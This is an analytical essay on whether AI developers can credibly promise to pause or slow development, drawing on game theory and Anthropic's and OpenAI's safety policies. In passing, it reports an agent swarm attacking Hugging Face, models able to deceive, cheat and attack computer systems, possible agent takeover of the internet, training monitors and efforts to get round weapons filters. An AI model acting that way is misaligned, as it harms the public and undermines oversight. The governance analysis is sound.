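# Can AI developers credibly commit to stop or slow down?

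## What makes a promise to stop credible

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies have said, in one form or another, that they would hold back if their models became too dangerous. Such a promise is easy to make, but a company that kept it could lose its lead, probably when its newest model looked most valuable. Do rivals, governments or the company's own staff have reason to rely on it?

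The question was mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave that attack and the speed at which AI had begun to build its own successors as two reasons for slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

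### What a developer can stop

"Pause" on its own is vague because a developer could halt several different activities. One is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Another is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model earns rewards for doing tasks well. The developer could also stop using the model internally, releasing it to the public, or having it work on building its successor. It can halt any one of these activities and carry on with most of the rest.

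Stopping one activity need not slow the others, because a developer can reassign its chips and researchers. Computers freed by stopping a pretraining run can be used for experiments or for reinforcement learning on an older model. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* stressed that OpenAI's August pause was narrow, covering two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. Holding back a public release probably slows capabilities the least. The company loses sales, but it keeps the model and can give researchers the computing power that customers would have used.

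A halt to using a model to build its successor would come closer to addressing Amodei's concern. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that he has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. That wait alone would not restrict sales.

Even a complete halt to one activity delays the next model only if other work has to wait for that activity. If the next model's pretraining run has three months left, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on an earlier model may not delay it.

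The companies prefer the word "pacing", which is looser still. It means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and Amodei wrote that it does not mean halting training. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A promise that doesn't specify an activity, a scale or a condition for starting again is very hard to break, so it is nearly useless to anyone who wants to rely on it.

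### Why an honest promise can fail

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how governments could reassure each other over AI, but its definitions also apply to companies. It defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future. A commitment is credible if the other side believes that its maker will uphold it. In game theory, the other side believes this because upholding the pledge will be the maker's best choice when the time comes, so a promise can be sincere when it is made and still not be credible.

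Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how a government can sincerely announce a plan and later have good reason to abandon it. Suppose a country is better off with no houses in a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, dams are worth their cost. The government announces that it will never build dams. People expect it to change its mind once families live on the plain, so they build houses there anyway, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented the houses and avoided the expense of the dams.

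The problem arises even though nobody is short-sighted and the government makes the best available choice at each date. By the time it decides whether to build dams, the houses are already there, so it has no reason to consider how the prospect of dams influenced the people who built the houses. In Kydland and Prescott's mathematics, the condition for the best overall plan includes a term for the effect of later policy on other people's earlier decisions, which is missing from the condition for the best later choice. The two choices agree only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to the outcome. Economists call this mismatch time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when made is no longer best when it must be carried out.

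An AI company can face the same problem. Suppose a firm promises to pause if its new model fails a safety test, and the promise earns it goodwill from customers and officials worth 3 (the units don't matter). The firm thinks the model has a one in five chance of failing. If it does fail, continuing is worth 10 to the firm and pausing is worth 4, so keeping the promise would mean giving up 6. The promise is worth making, because the firm gains 3 in goodwill and its expected loss is 1.2. But once the model has failed, the firm has already benefited from the goodwill, and it gains 6 more by continuing than by pausing.

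Customers and officials can make this calculation in advance. If they do, they won't believe the promise or give the firm any goodwill for it. The firm then loses a bargain it wanted because it was free to break its word.

A penalty can make the promise credible, but only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain, which is 6 here. The penalty includes anything the firm would lose, from a fine to the departure of its best researchers. It must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of discovery. If outsiders have a one in two chance of discovering a breach, the penalty must exceed 12, and if they have a one in ten chance, it must exceed 60.

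Better inspection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment. If the chance of discovery rises from one half to nine tenths, a penalty just under 7 is enough. This is the argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, nearly employee-level access to a company. Amodei calls them the key step in making promises about pacing verifiable.

A penalty that looks heavy today may also be too light by the time it matters. Powerful AI could bring gains so large that sums which are enormous by today's standards would look trivial, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. In the example, if continuing is worth 40 by the time the model fails the test, the gain from breaking the promise is 36, and with even odds of discovery the penalty must exceed 72. A fine of 15, which was ample when the firm agreed to it, would no longer be enough to deter it. Patell and Guest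 add that the people who decide may be replaced or change their minds, so a promise made today may be weak evidence of what the leadership will do later.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

If the firm would gain from being believed, it has a reason to limit its own choices. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller, who can see the bet, has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

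An arrangement like the bet is a commitment device. Schelling pointed out that it can fail because the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A company that gives its own board the power to enforce a pause has the same weakness if the board can waive the rule, because people who oppose the pause can try to persuade the board to lift it.

A promise is convincing only if whoever makes it can be held to it and others can see whether it has been kept. Schelling remarked that companies count the right to be sued among their privileges, because nobody would lend to or contract with a firm that could not be held to its word. A contractor with no assets to pay damages has the same problem. If the parties can't observe what they care about, they may have to write their bargain around something they can observe. For AI, this might mean counting the chips in use when the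 real worry is what the model can do.

He also advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment, since everyone can foresee that the parties will use any loophole once enforcement hurts them. He recommended small steps as well. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity provided the other does, both will be tempted to cheat, but if they alternate small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Two AI companies could in principle do the same by pausing a week at a time.

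In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties hands by doing something that will hurt him later only if he backs down, typically making a public pledge that voters will punish him for breaking. A leader sinks costs by spending resources up front that he loses whatever happens afterwards, as when a state mobilises troops. By Fearon's definition, quoted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), sinking costs does not change the relative value of the leader's later options.

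That clause matters a great deal for AI companies, because money spent on safety research does not guarantee a pause. In the earlier example, the firm gets 10 from continuing and 4 from pausing. If it commits itself to a certain penalty of 7 for continuing, continuing is worth only 3, so it pauses. If it instead spends 5 on a safety laboratory, both options fall by 5, and continuing still beats pausing by 6. A firm that cared only about goodwill would be unlikely to spend 5 to gain 3, so the spending is evidence that the firm values the safety work for its own sake, but it does not change the choice the firm will face. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. AI companies still confuse the two in their announcements.

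Quek added two more kinds of cost, instalments that the sender must incur in future whatever it does, and upfront costs that it can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments, all four kinds made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only recoverable costs did so when it was low. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI and classed public commitments to test models as tying hands. By the arithmetic above, that label fits only if somebody would penalise the company for skipping the tests.

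AI developers may not volunteer for a penalty large enough to make a promise to stop credible. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from the record of the Cold War that states mostly avoided such penalties, because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. A needless pause is far less disastrous than a needless nuclear war, but companies are reluctant for the same reason. They cannot be sure in advance that the promise will suit the situation in which they have to keep it.

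### If-then commitments

Since about 2023, promises to stop have usually been if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated safety measure, or to pause, if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy or keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

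If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the danger can agree on the rule. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away gives up almost nothing by signing. The required response can also vary with the level of risk. Under the OpenAI framework that Karnofsky described, a model rated "high" for risk after safeguards could not be released to customers, and one rated "critical" could not be developed further.

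The weak point of a conditional promise to stop is deciding whether the condition has been met. The company usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself, so it can avoid the penalty for breaking the promise by never finding that the condition has been met. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic gave the incentive to do this as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause. Honest testing can also be inconclusive. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) a wide grey zone between failing to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but nine months later it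 still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A narrower rule can avoid much of this. OpenAI now has automated monitors that flag suspicious behaviour during training, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm, they are to pause the activity. The rule sets an explicit deadline and requires a pause when staff are unsure, much as Schelling would have wanted. The promise is also easy to keep, because OpenAI loses little by halting one run for a few hours. Equally precise wording would do far less to make a promise to give up a year's lead credible.

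Karnofsky's primer also allowed for an escape clause that frees a company from its promise if a rival outside the scheme is about to overtake it. The value of the promise then depends on what other companies do.

### Three games between rivals

In the penalty example, the values of continuing and pausing were fixed, but in practice both depend on whether the firm's rivals pause. Game theorists study such situations with tables of payoffs. In the tables below, companies A and B each choose to race or to pause. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

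In the prisoner's dilemma a company does best by racing while its rival pauses, and worst by pausing while its rival races.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple game, developers A and B each choose whether to race or pause. Each gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both pausing. A bare promise to pause is therefore not believable, and if A bound itself to pause while B stayed free, B would race and A would get its worst result. Schelling used a game of this shape to explain why people need enforceable promises. Only the second mover needs to be able to bind itself if the two move in turn, but both do if they move at the same time. A penalty of more than 1 for racing, applied to both, would make pausing the better choice for each, whatever the other did.

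The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to pause if B will, so the promise needs no penalty behind it. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause, and the same is true for B. Two companies that both prefer a joint pause can therefore end up racing because neither is sure the other will pause. Inspection and open declarations help most in this game, and fines help little.

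Chicken is the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Racing together is now the worst result for both, so a company that expects its rival to race would rather pause. A's promise to pause is easy to believe, but if B believes it, B's best reply is to race. With these numbers, A should race if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause, which is the reverse of the stag hunt. In chicken, a company gains by committing to race. Schelling's driver who speeds up until he cannot stop forces the other driver to give way, provided the other sees this in time and has not done the same.

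Which table fits depends largely on what the companies believe about the danger. If falling behind looks worse than sharing the risk of a reckless race, they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It is a prisoner's dilemma if a company would still want to race once it was sure its rival had stopped, and a stag hunt if it would then prefer to stop too. If the shared risk looks worse than falling behind, they are playing chicken. The companies may also disagree about which game they are in.

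People inside the companies read the situation differently. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. That pressure is consistent with both games in which a company that pauses alone does worst. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, which is the remedy for a stag hunt. Five months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not think of the race as a coordination problem at all, and that he did not find it plausible that the rest of the field would slow down if Anthropic did.

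## The view that no company can stop alone

Karnofsky's doubt that others would follow Anthropic is part of a larger argument, which the company adopted as policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which in that version withdrew the promise to pause, describes a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to work on safety while others continue without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its chance to do useful safety research. Karnofsky also expected the companies not far behind the frontier to treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity, probably with better prospects of raising money and hiring, and he thought Anthropic itself would simply look deluded.

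This is a stronger claim than that a pause is expensive. The firm in the earlier example broke its word because it gained by doing so. If the argument is right, a firm that cared only about safety would also break its word, because it would believe that keeping it made a disaster more likely. Penalties would also be less effective, since a board member or regulator who accepted the argument would be reluctant to punish the firm for continuing.

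A company that pauses alone can raise or lower the overall risk of disaster, depending on how much the pause helps its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company leads a less careful rival and has an 80% chance of reaching very powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is 5% if the careful company is first and 15% if the rival is, so the overall risk is 7%. A six-month pause in development would cut the 5% to 3%, but it would also raise the rival's chance of being first from 20% to 60%, and the overall risk would rise to 10.2%. If the careful company had a longer lead, the same pause might raise the rival's chance only to 30%, and the overall risk would fall to 6.6%. With these numbers, the pause lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below one in three.

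The argument also requires the rival to be riskier. If its risk were 5% too, even the pause that raised the rival's chance to 60% would reduce the overall danger, from 5% to 4.2%. So the argument holds only when the lead is short and the rivals are less careful. Each company judges both conditions for itself, and any leading developer can believe that it is the careful one. One critic of Anthropic's new policy objected that a company's caution can change. A careful company that matches a reckless one's speed to stay ahead takes on some of the same risk, moving from 5% towards 15%.

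Anthropic's leaders have been inconsistent about how much being in the lead matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In November, Amodei (2026) conceded in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that isn't leading can still pull others towards safer practices, though less powerfully. If so, a company that gives up the lead loses less than people who make this argument suppose.

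### Promises and their exits

OpenAI shared this worry about racing but reached a different conclusion. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The argument against pausing alone doesn't apply to this promise, because OpenAI would be leaving the lead to a careful developer. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, and a company is unlikely to decide that about a rival it has competed with bitterly for years.

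At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made what seems a firmer commitment. Each promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. This promise didn't depend on what rivals did. But each company could set its own thresholds, so one that thought a risk tolerable because others were already taking it could write that into its thresholds.

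The companies' own frameworks deal with rivals more openly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped devise the first of these policies in 2023 and suggested that developers include an exception in case rivals rushed ahead. A developer using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to make that announcement, so the requirement discourages developers from using the exception.

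The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, check that it was not adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. It presented its measures partly as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar, even if no rival had released a dangerous system.

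### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic at first went further than either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original sorted these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in once it knew more.

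Even this policy included a footnote, from October 2024, that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the old policy had applied regardless of what other developers did, which slightly overstated how absolute the policy was.

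Anthropic had also been loosening the details of its commitments for some time. In October 2024 it replaced several fixed testing rules with general ones and lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, having missed the old deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that belonged to the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed this out two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, without having defined ASL-4 as promised. That month Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It had reasons for each change, and explained the last by saying that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards,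 and hardly at all from staff stealing the model. Still, it tended to soften requirements shortly before they would have become awkward to meet.

The core promise survived all of this, and it did some good. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old one had pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky agrees that the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to trick into giving such help. The filters took work from many teams, but Anthropic could build them alone, at a reasonable cost, without falling behind its competitors.

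Keeping the promise had required little sacrifice for two and a half years, but the next levels would have required a very large one. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds for those levels within two years, and that people understood the policy to require security against state-backed thieves at that point. He saw no plausible way to meet that standard in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect was similar. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

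### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards, such as requiring a strong argument that a model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe, are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. The company mostly promises to publish information about its models and plans. It will issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and it will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

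Anthropic has met at least some of these goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters as effectively as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic finished in October, almost three months early. The goal was useful and fairly ambitious, but meeting it didn't require anyone to stop training a model.

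Even if Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own impose a high risk across the industry, it may also now go ahead on the ground that its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must then publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. It also needs explicit approval from above the chief executive. This resembles the exit option METR set out in 2023, except that Anthropic no longer has to break a general rule to use it.

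What remains of Anthropic's promise to hold back is in an appendix on competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their safety. If a single competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

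These promises are easiest to believe when a company has a long lead or all its rivals are careful, because the argument against pausing alone is weakest then. Anthropic promises no delay in the harder case, a close race with at least one careless rival. Karnofsky regards the appendix as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

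Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) says was already true. This is of little use to outsiders, because it doesn't tell them when the company will pause. Another April revision gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, more say over outside reviews. In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need.

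The July revision bears most directly on a promise to stop, because it changed the definition of a highly capable model. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models would normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic also decided that steady overall progress would not count, even if AI was greatly speeding up research while another factor slowed it by as much. It reasoned that such a balance might well last, and it wanted the threshold to catch the start of a runaway process.

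Four months later, Anthropic appears to have reached its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said the threshold should be treated as met. Anthropic had not built a system that could improve itself without help, but the policy also counts acceleration that the company only expects.

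If the report is right, the appendix is no longer hypothetical, but it still seems unlikely to require a delay. Anthropic is in a close race, and the appendix makes no commitment for that case. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged in September that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field together, which makes it hard to have clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic would also struggle to find strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

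### Whether the old policy was binding

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic has given up less than it seems. He helped METR develop these policies in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never a central goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and build agreement about the risks, none of which required an ironclad promise. He wishes the original text had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment, and he thinks the companies were never going to take the most expensive measures alone, whatever they had written.

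He also argues that the promise was doing harm. In his view, an impossible target discourages honest findings of danger and distorts planning, because people work towards the letter of a standard they can't meet instead of making smaller, real improvements. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. He concedes that keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the escape clause would not obviously have been wrong, though he leans against it. But he thinks the new roadmap was incompatible with the old promises, because Anthropic's teams needed to know which kind of goal to work towards.

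Critics answered that Anthropic's staff had described the policy differently. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When he asked them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push capabilities forward, he said, they replied that such talk had been vague but that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Others said people had chosen their careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in these claims but said he had seen few specifics and could not remember encountering anything like this himself.

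A defender of the old policy replied that its text had set out clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that he had never claimed the text could not change. The critics took this as conceding their point. One of them wrote that the condition that mattered was whether the leadership thought a pause was a good idea, since otherwise it would rewrite the policy.

The critics have the stronger argument here. Karnofsky's writing did generally mention escape clauses and present regulation as the aim, but he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, and his intentions can't settle what other employees told people before then. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment in its text. It gained the goodwill that such a commitment earns, then withdrew the commitment when keeping it looked likely to delay its work by years. This is close to the example in the previous section, where the firm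 gains by promising and gains again by breaking its word, except that Anthropic amended the policy openly before it had to act on the promise.

Commentators disagree about how much that openness is worth. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken them and had made future coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second piece, Mowshowitz advised readers to treat the new version as a plan of action, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Williams and Freund thought that being honest about constraints was better on balance than retaining commitments the company wouldn't follow, but they feared that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

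Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a company pausing alone, and he has described them in a private document. But he doubts that anyone can write them down well enough to be bound by them, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing. This may be a sensible way to make decisions, but outsiders cannot rely on a private document.

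### From stopping alone to stopping together

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was asking for a joint slowdown. On 4 June its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. Scientific American highlighted the company's internal evidence that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before. The Council on Foreign Relations read the essay as an appeal to rivals to help build an arms control system for AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and might one day want a brake.

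Anthropic made any slowdown or pause conditional on proof that others were doing the same. Samaa TV reported that the company undertook to research with others the systems needed for a credible slowdown or pause. Developers could use these systems to verify that their counterparts around the world had stopped or slowed, and that nobody was using the slowdown to race ahead in secret. Verdict quoted the essay's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a pause without countries such as China might achieve nothing. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic also planned to bring policymakers, researchers and civil society into the discussion. A company could take this position because it never wanted to pause, or because it sincerely wanted a joint pause but had no way to arrange one.

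The *Pacing the Frontier* statement followed in July. It matters here mainly because its signatories work for several competing developers. When Anthropic alone says that competition prevents it from slowing down, a listener may suspect an excuse. The signatories described the same pressure, which is decent evidence that it exists, though a company under intense pressure can still have some freedom to slow down.

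Amodei's September essay considered how much room there was to slow down. He argued that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those early models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Now that models could deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, he thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet.

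He then divided the remedy by who could carry it out. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators immediately, regardless of what others did. Limiting the speed of progress would require the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries and, because of legal obstacles, their governments. Beyond that, the United States would have to deal with China. Admitting evaluators, the step he was willing to take alone, doesn't slow anything down. He presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a company pausing alone would have to give up.

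Anthropic has since moved a little beyond this, with its pretraining delay of at least six weeks. In an October roadmap, it also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). So a company can slow down alone when the delay is short enough, but the argument that no company can stop alone was always about longer delays.

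### "We would stop"

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. One reason he gave was his belief that AI can be built safely, and he added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This sounds like an unconditional promise, since he did not mention rivals.

The trigger is a change of belief about whether anyone can build AI safely. No single test result could establish that no one can. If a model deceives its developers, or a swarm of agents escapes, a person who believes safe AI is possible can conclude that the work needs more time or better methods. Amodei would naturally reach this conclusion, because he holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and someone who thinks so will usually take bad news as a reason to make better choices. The Hugging Face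 attack alarmed him enough to ask for a slowdown, but he still believed that safe AI was possible.

It is also hard to say who would know that the time to stop had come. Evaluators with access to the company might see a dangerous model or a neglected safeguard, but they cannot see what its leaders believe. Anthropic promises to say in its Risk Reports when it considers a model seriously dangerous. Under its own policy, however, it does not necessarily have to stop after finding a high risk, because it can argue that its models add little to a danger that others are creating anyway.

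This last point makes the promise hard to reconcile with the rest of Anthropic's position. If pausing alone is harmful because it gives careless companies the lead, greater danger does not make it harmless. The promise and the position would be consistent only if Anthropic came to think that its own models were about as dangerous as anyone else's. In the example at the start of this section, the careful company's risk would have risen from 5% to 15%, and it would no longer matter which company got there first. Stopping would then make the world no less safe and might give it more time. But a company that has built its identity on being more careful than others would find it very hard to admit that its models were no safer than theirs.

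In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would find out and stop if it could not. He also wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer matters for the other promises because, if Amodei thinks a pause undesirable even then, rivals' behaviour is not what makes him oppose one.

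### Waiting for everyone

A company can easily promise to stop once all its rivals have stopped, because it may never have to act on that promise. Suppose five rivals each have an 80% chance of joining a pause and proving it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 33%, and with ten rivals it is 11%. Any one of them can release all the others from their promises by refusing. The wording also matters, because two companies that each promise to stop after the other has stopped can both keep training at full speed indefinitely without breaking their promises.

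The response to Amodei's September essay gave this objection some support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him. But as Alberto recounts, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. By November the White House had backed outside evaluators across the industry and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but neither measure obliges anyone to slow down.

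Defenders of conditional promises can reply that when a company publicly states its conditions for stopping, its rivals and its government can test the promise by meeting them. If the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would rather pause than race as long as the others pause too, they also need to tell one another so. Karnofsky thinks an offer to pause if others do is most convincing when it comes from the leader. On this view, Anthropic does more for a joint slowdown by staying ahead and offering one than by giving up its position to set an example.

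The reply is reasonable, but it works much better for some promises than for others. A pause requires only the developers close enough to take the lead while the others wait. If Alberto is right that two American companies dominate the frontier, Anthropic may need only one rival to join a short pause and a few more to join a long one. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, which would reduce the number further. If each rival has the same 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 33% with five rivals and 64% with two. If a promise named those rivals, the activity to be halted and the proof Anthropic would accept, its conditions could actually be met, and Anthropic would then have to stop. The appendix on competitors names no companies, and it lets Anthropic decide whether the evidence about them is good enough.

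## The view that shared risk can make rivals slow down

If one AI company stops, its rivals may have selfish reasons to hold back too, because a large enough disaster would ruin all of them. The argument that no company can stop alone assumes that the rivals would carry on. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Amodei agreed, but added that an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce.

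In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from that exchange and model two companies that can each stop once and for all. A month later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they let the companies slow down, stop and start again as they like, which is closer to what the real companies now propose. They find that two companies that care only about profit can slow down without a government making them if the danger is large compared with the profit from going faster. This is easier if each company can quickly see what the other is doing.

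### Two companies and a safety line

At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance its models, from 0 (a full pause in development) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, so a company that pauses keeps what it has built. Safety is the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions are ready for. It advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, safety advances half as fast as a racing company's capability.

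The danger depends only on the more capable company. There is no risk while that company stays at or below the safety line, but once it crosses the line, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, stays the same or rises as the company gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the company pauses above the line, its existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

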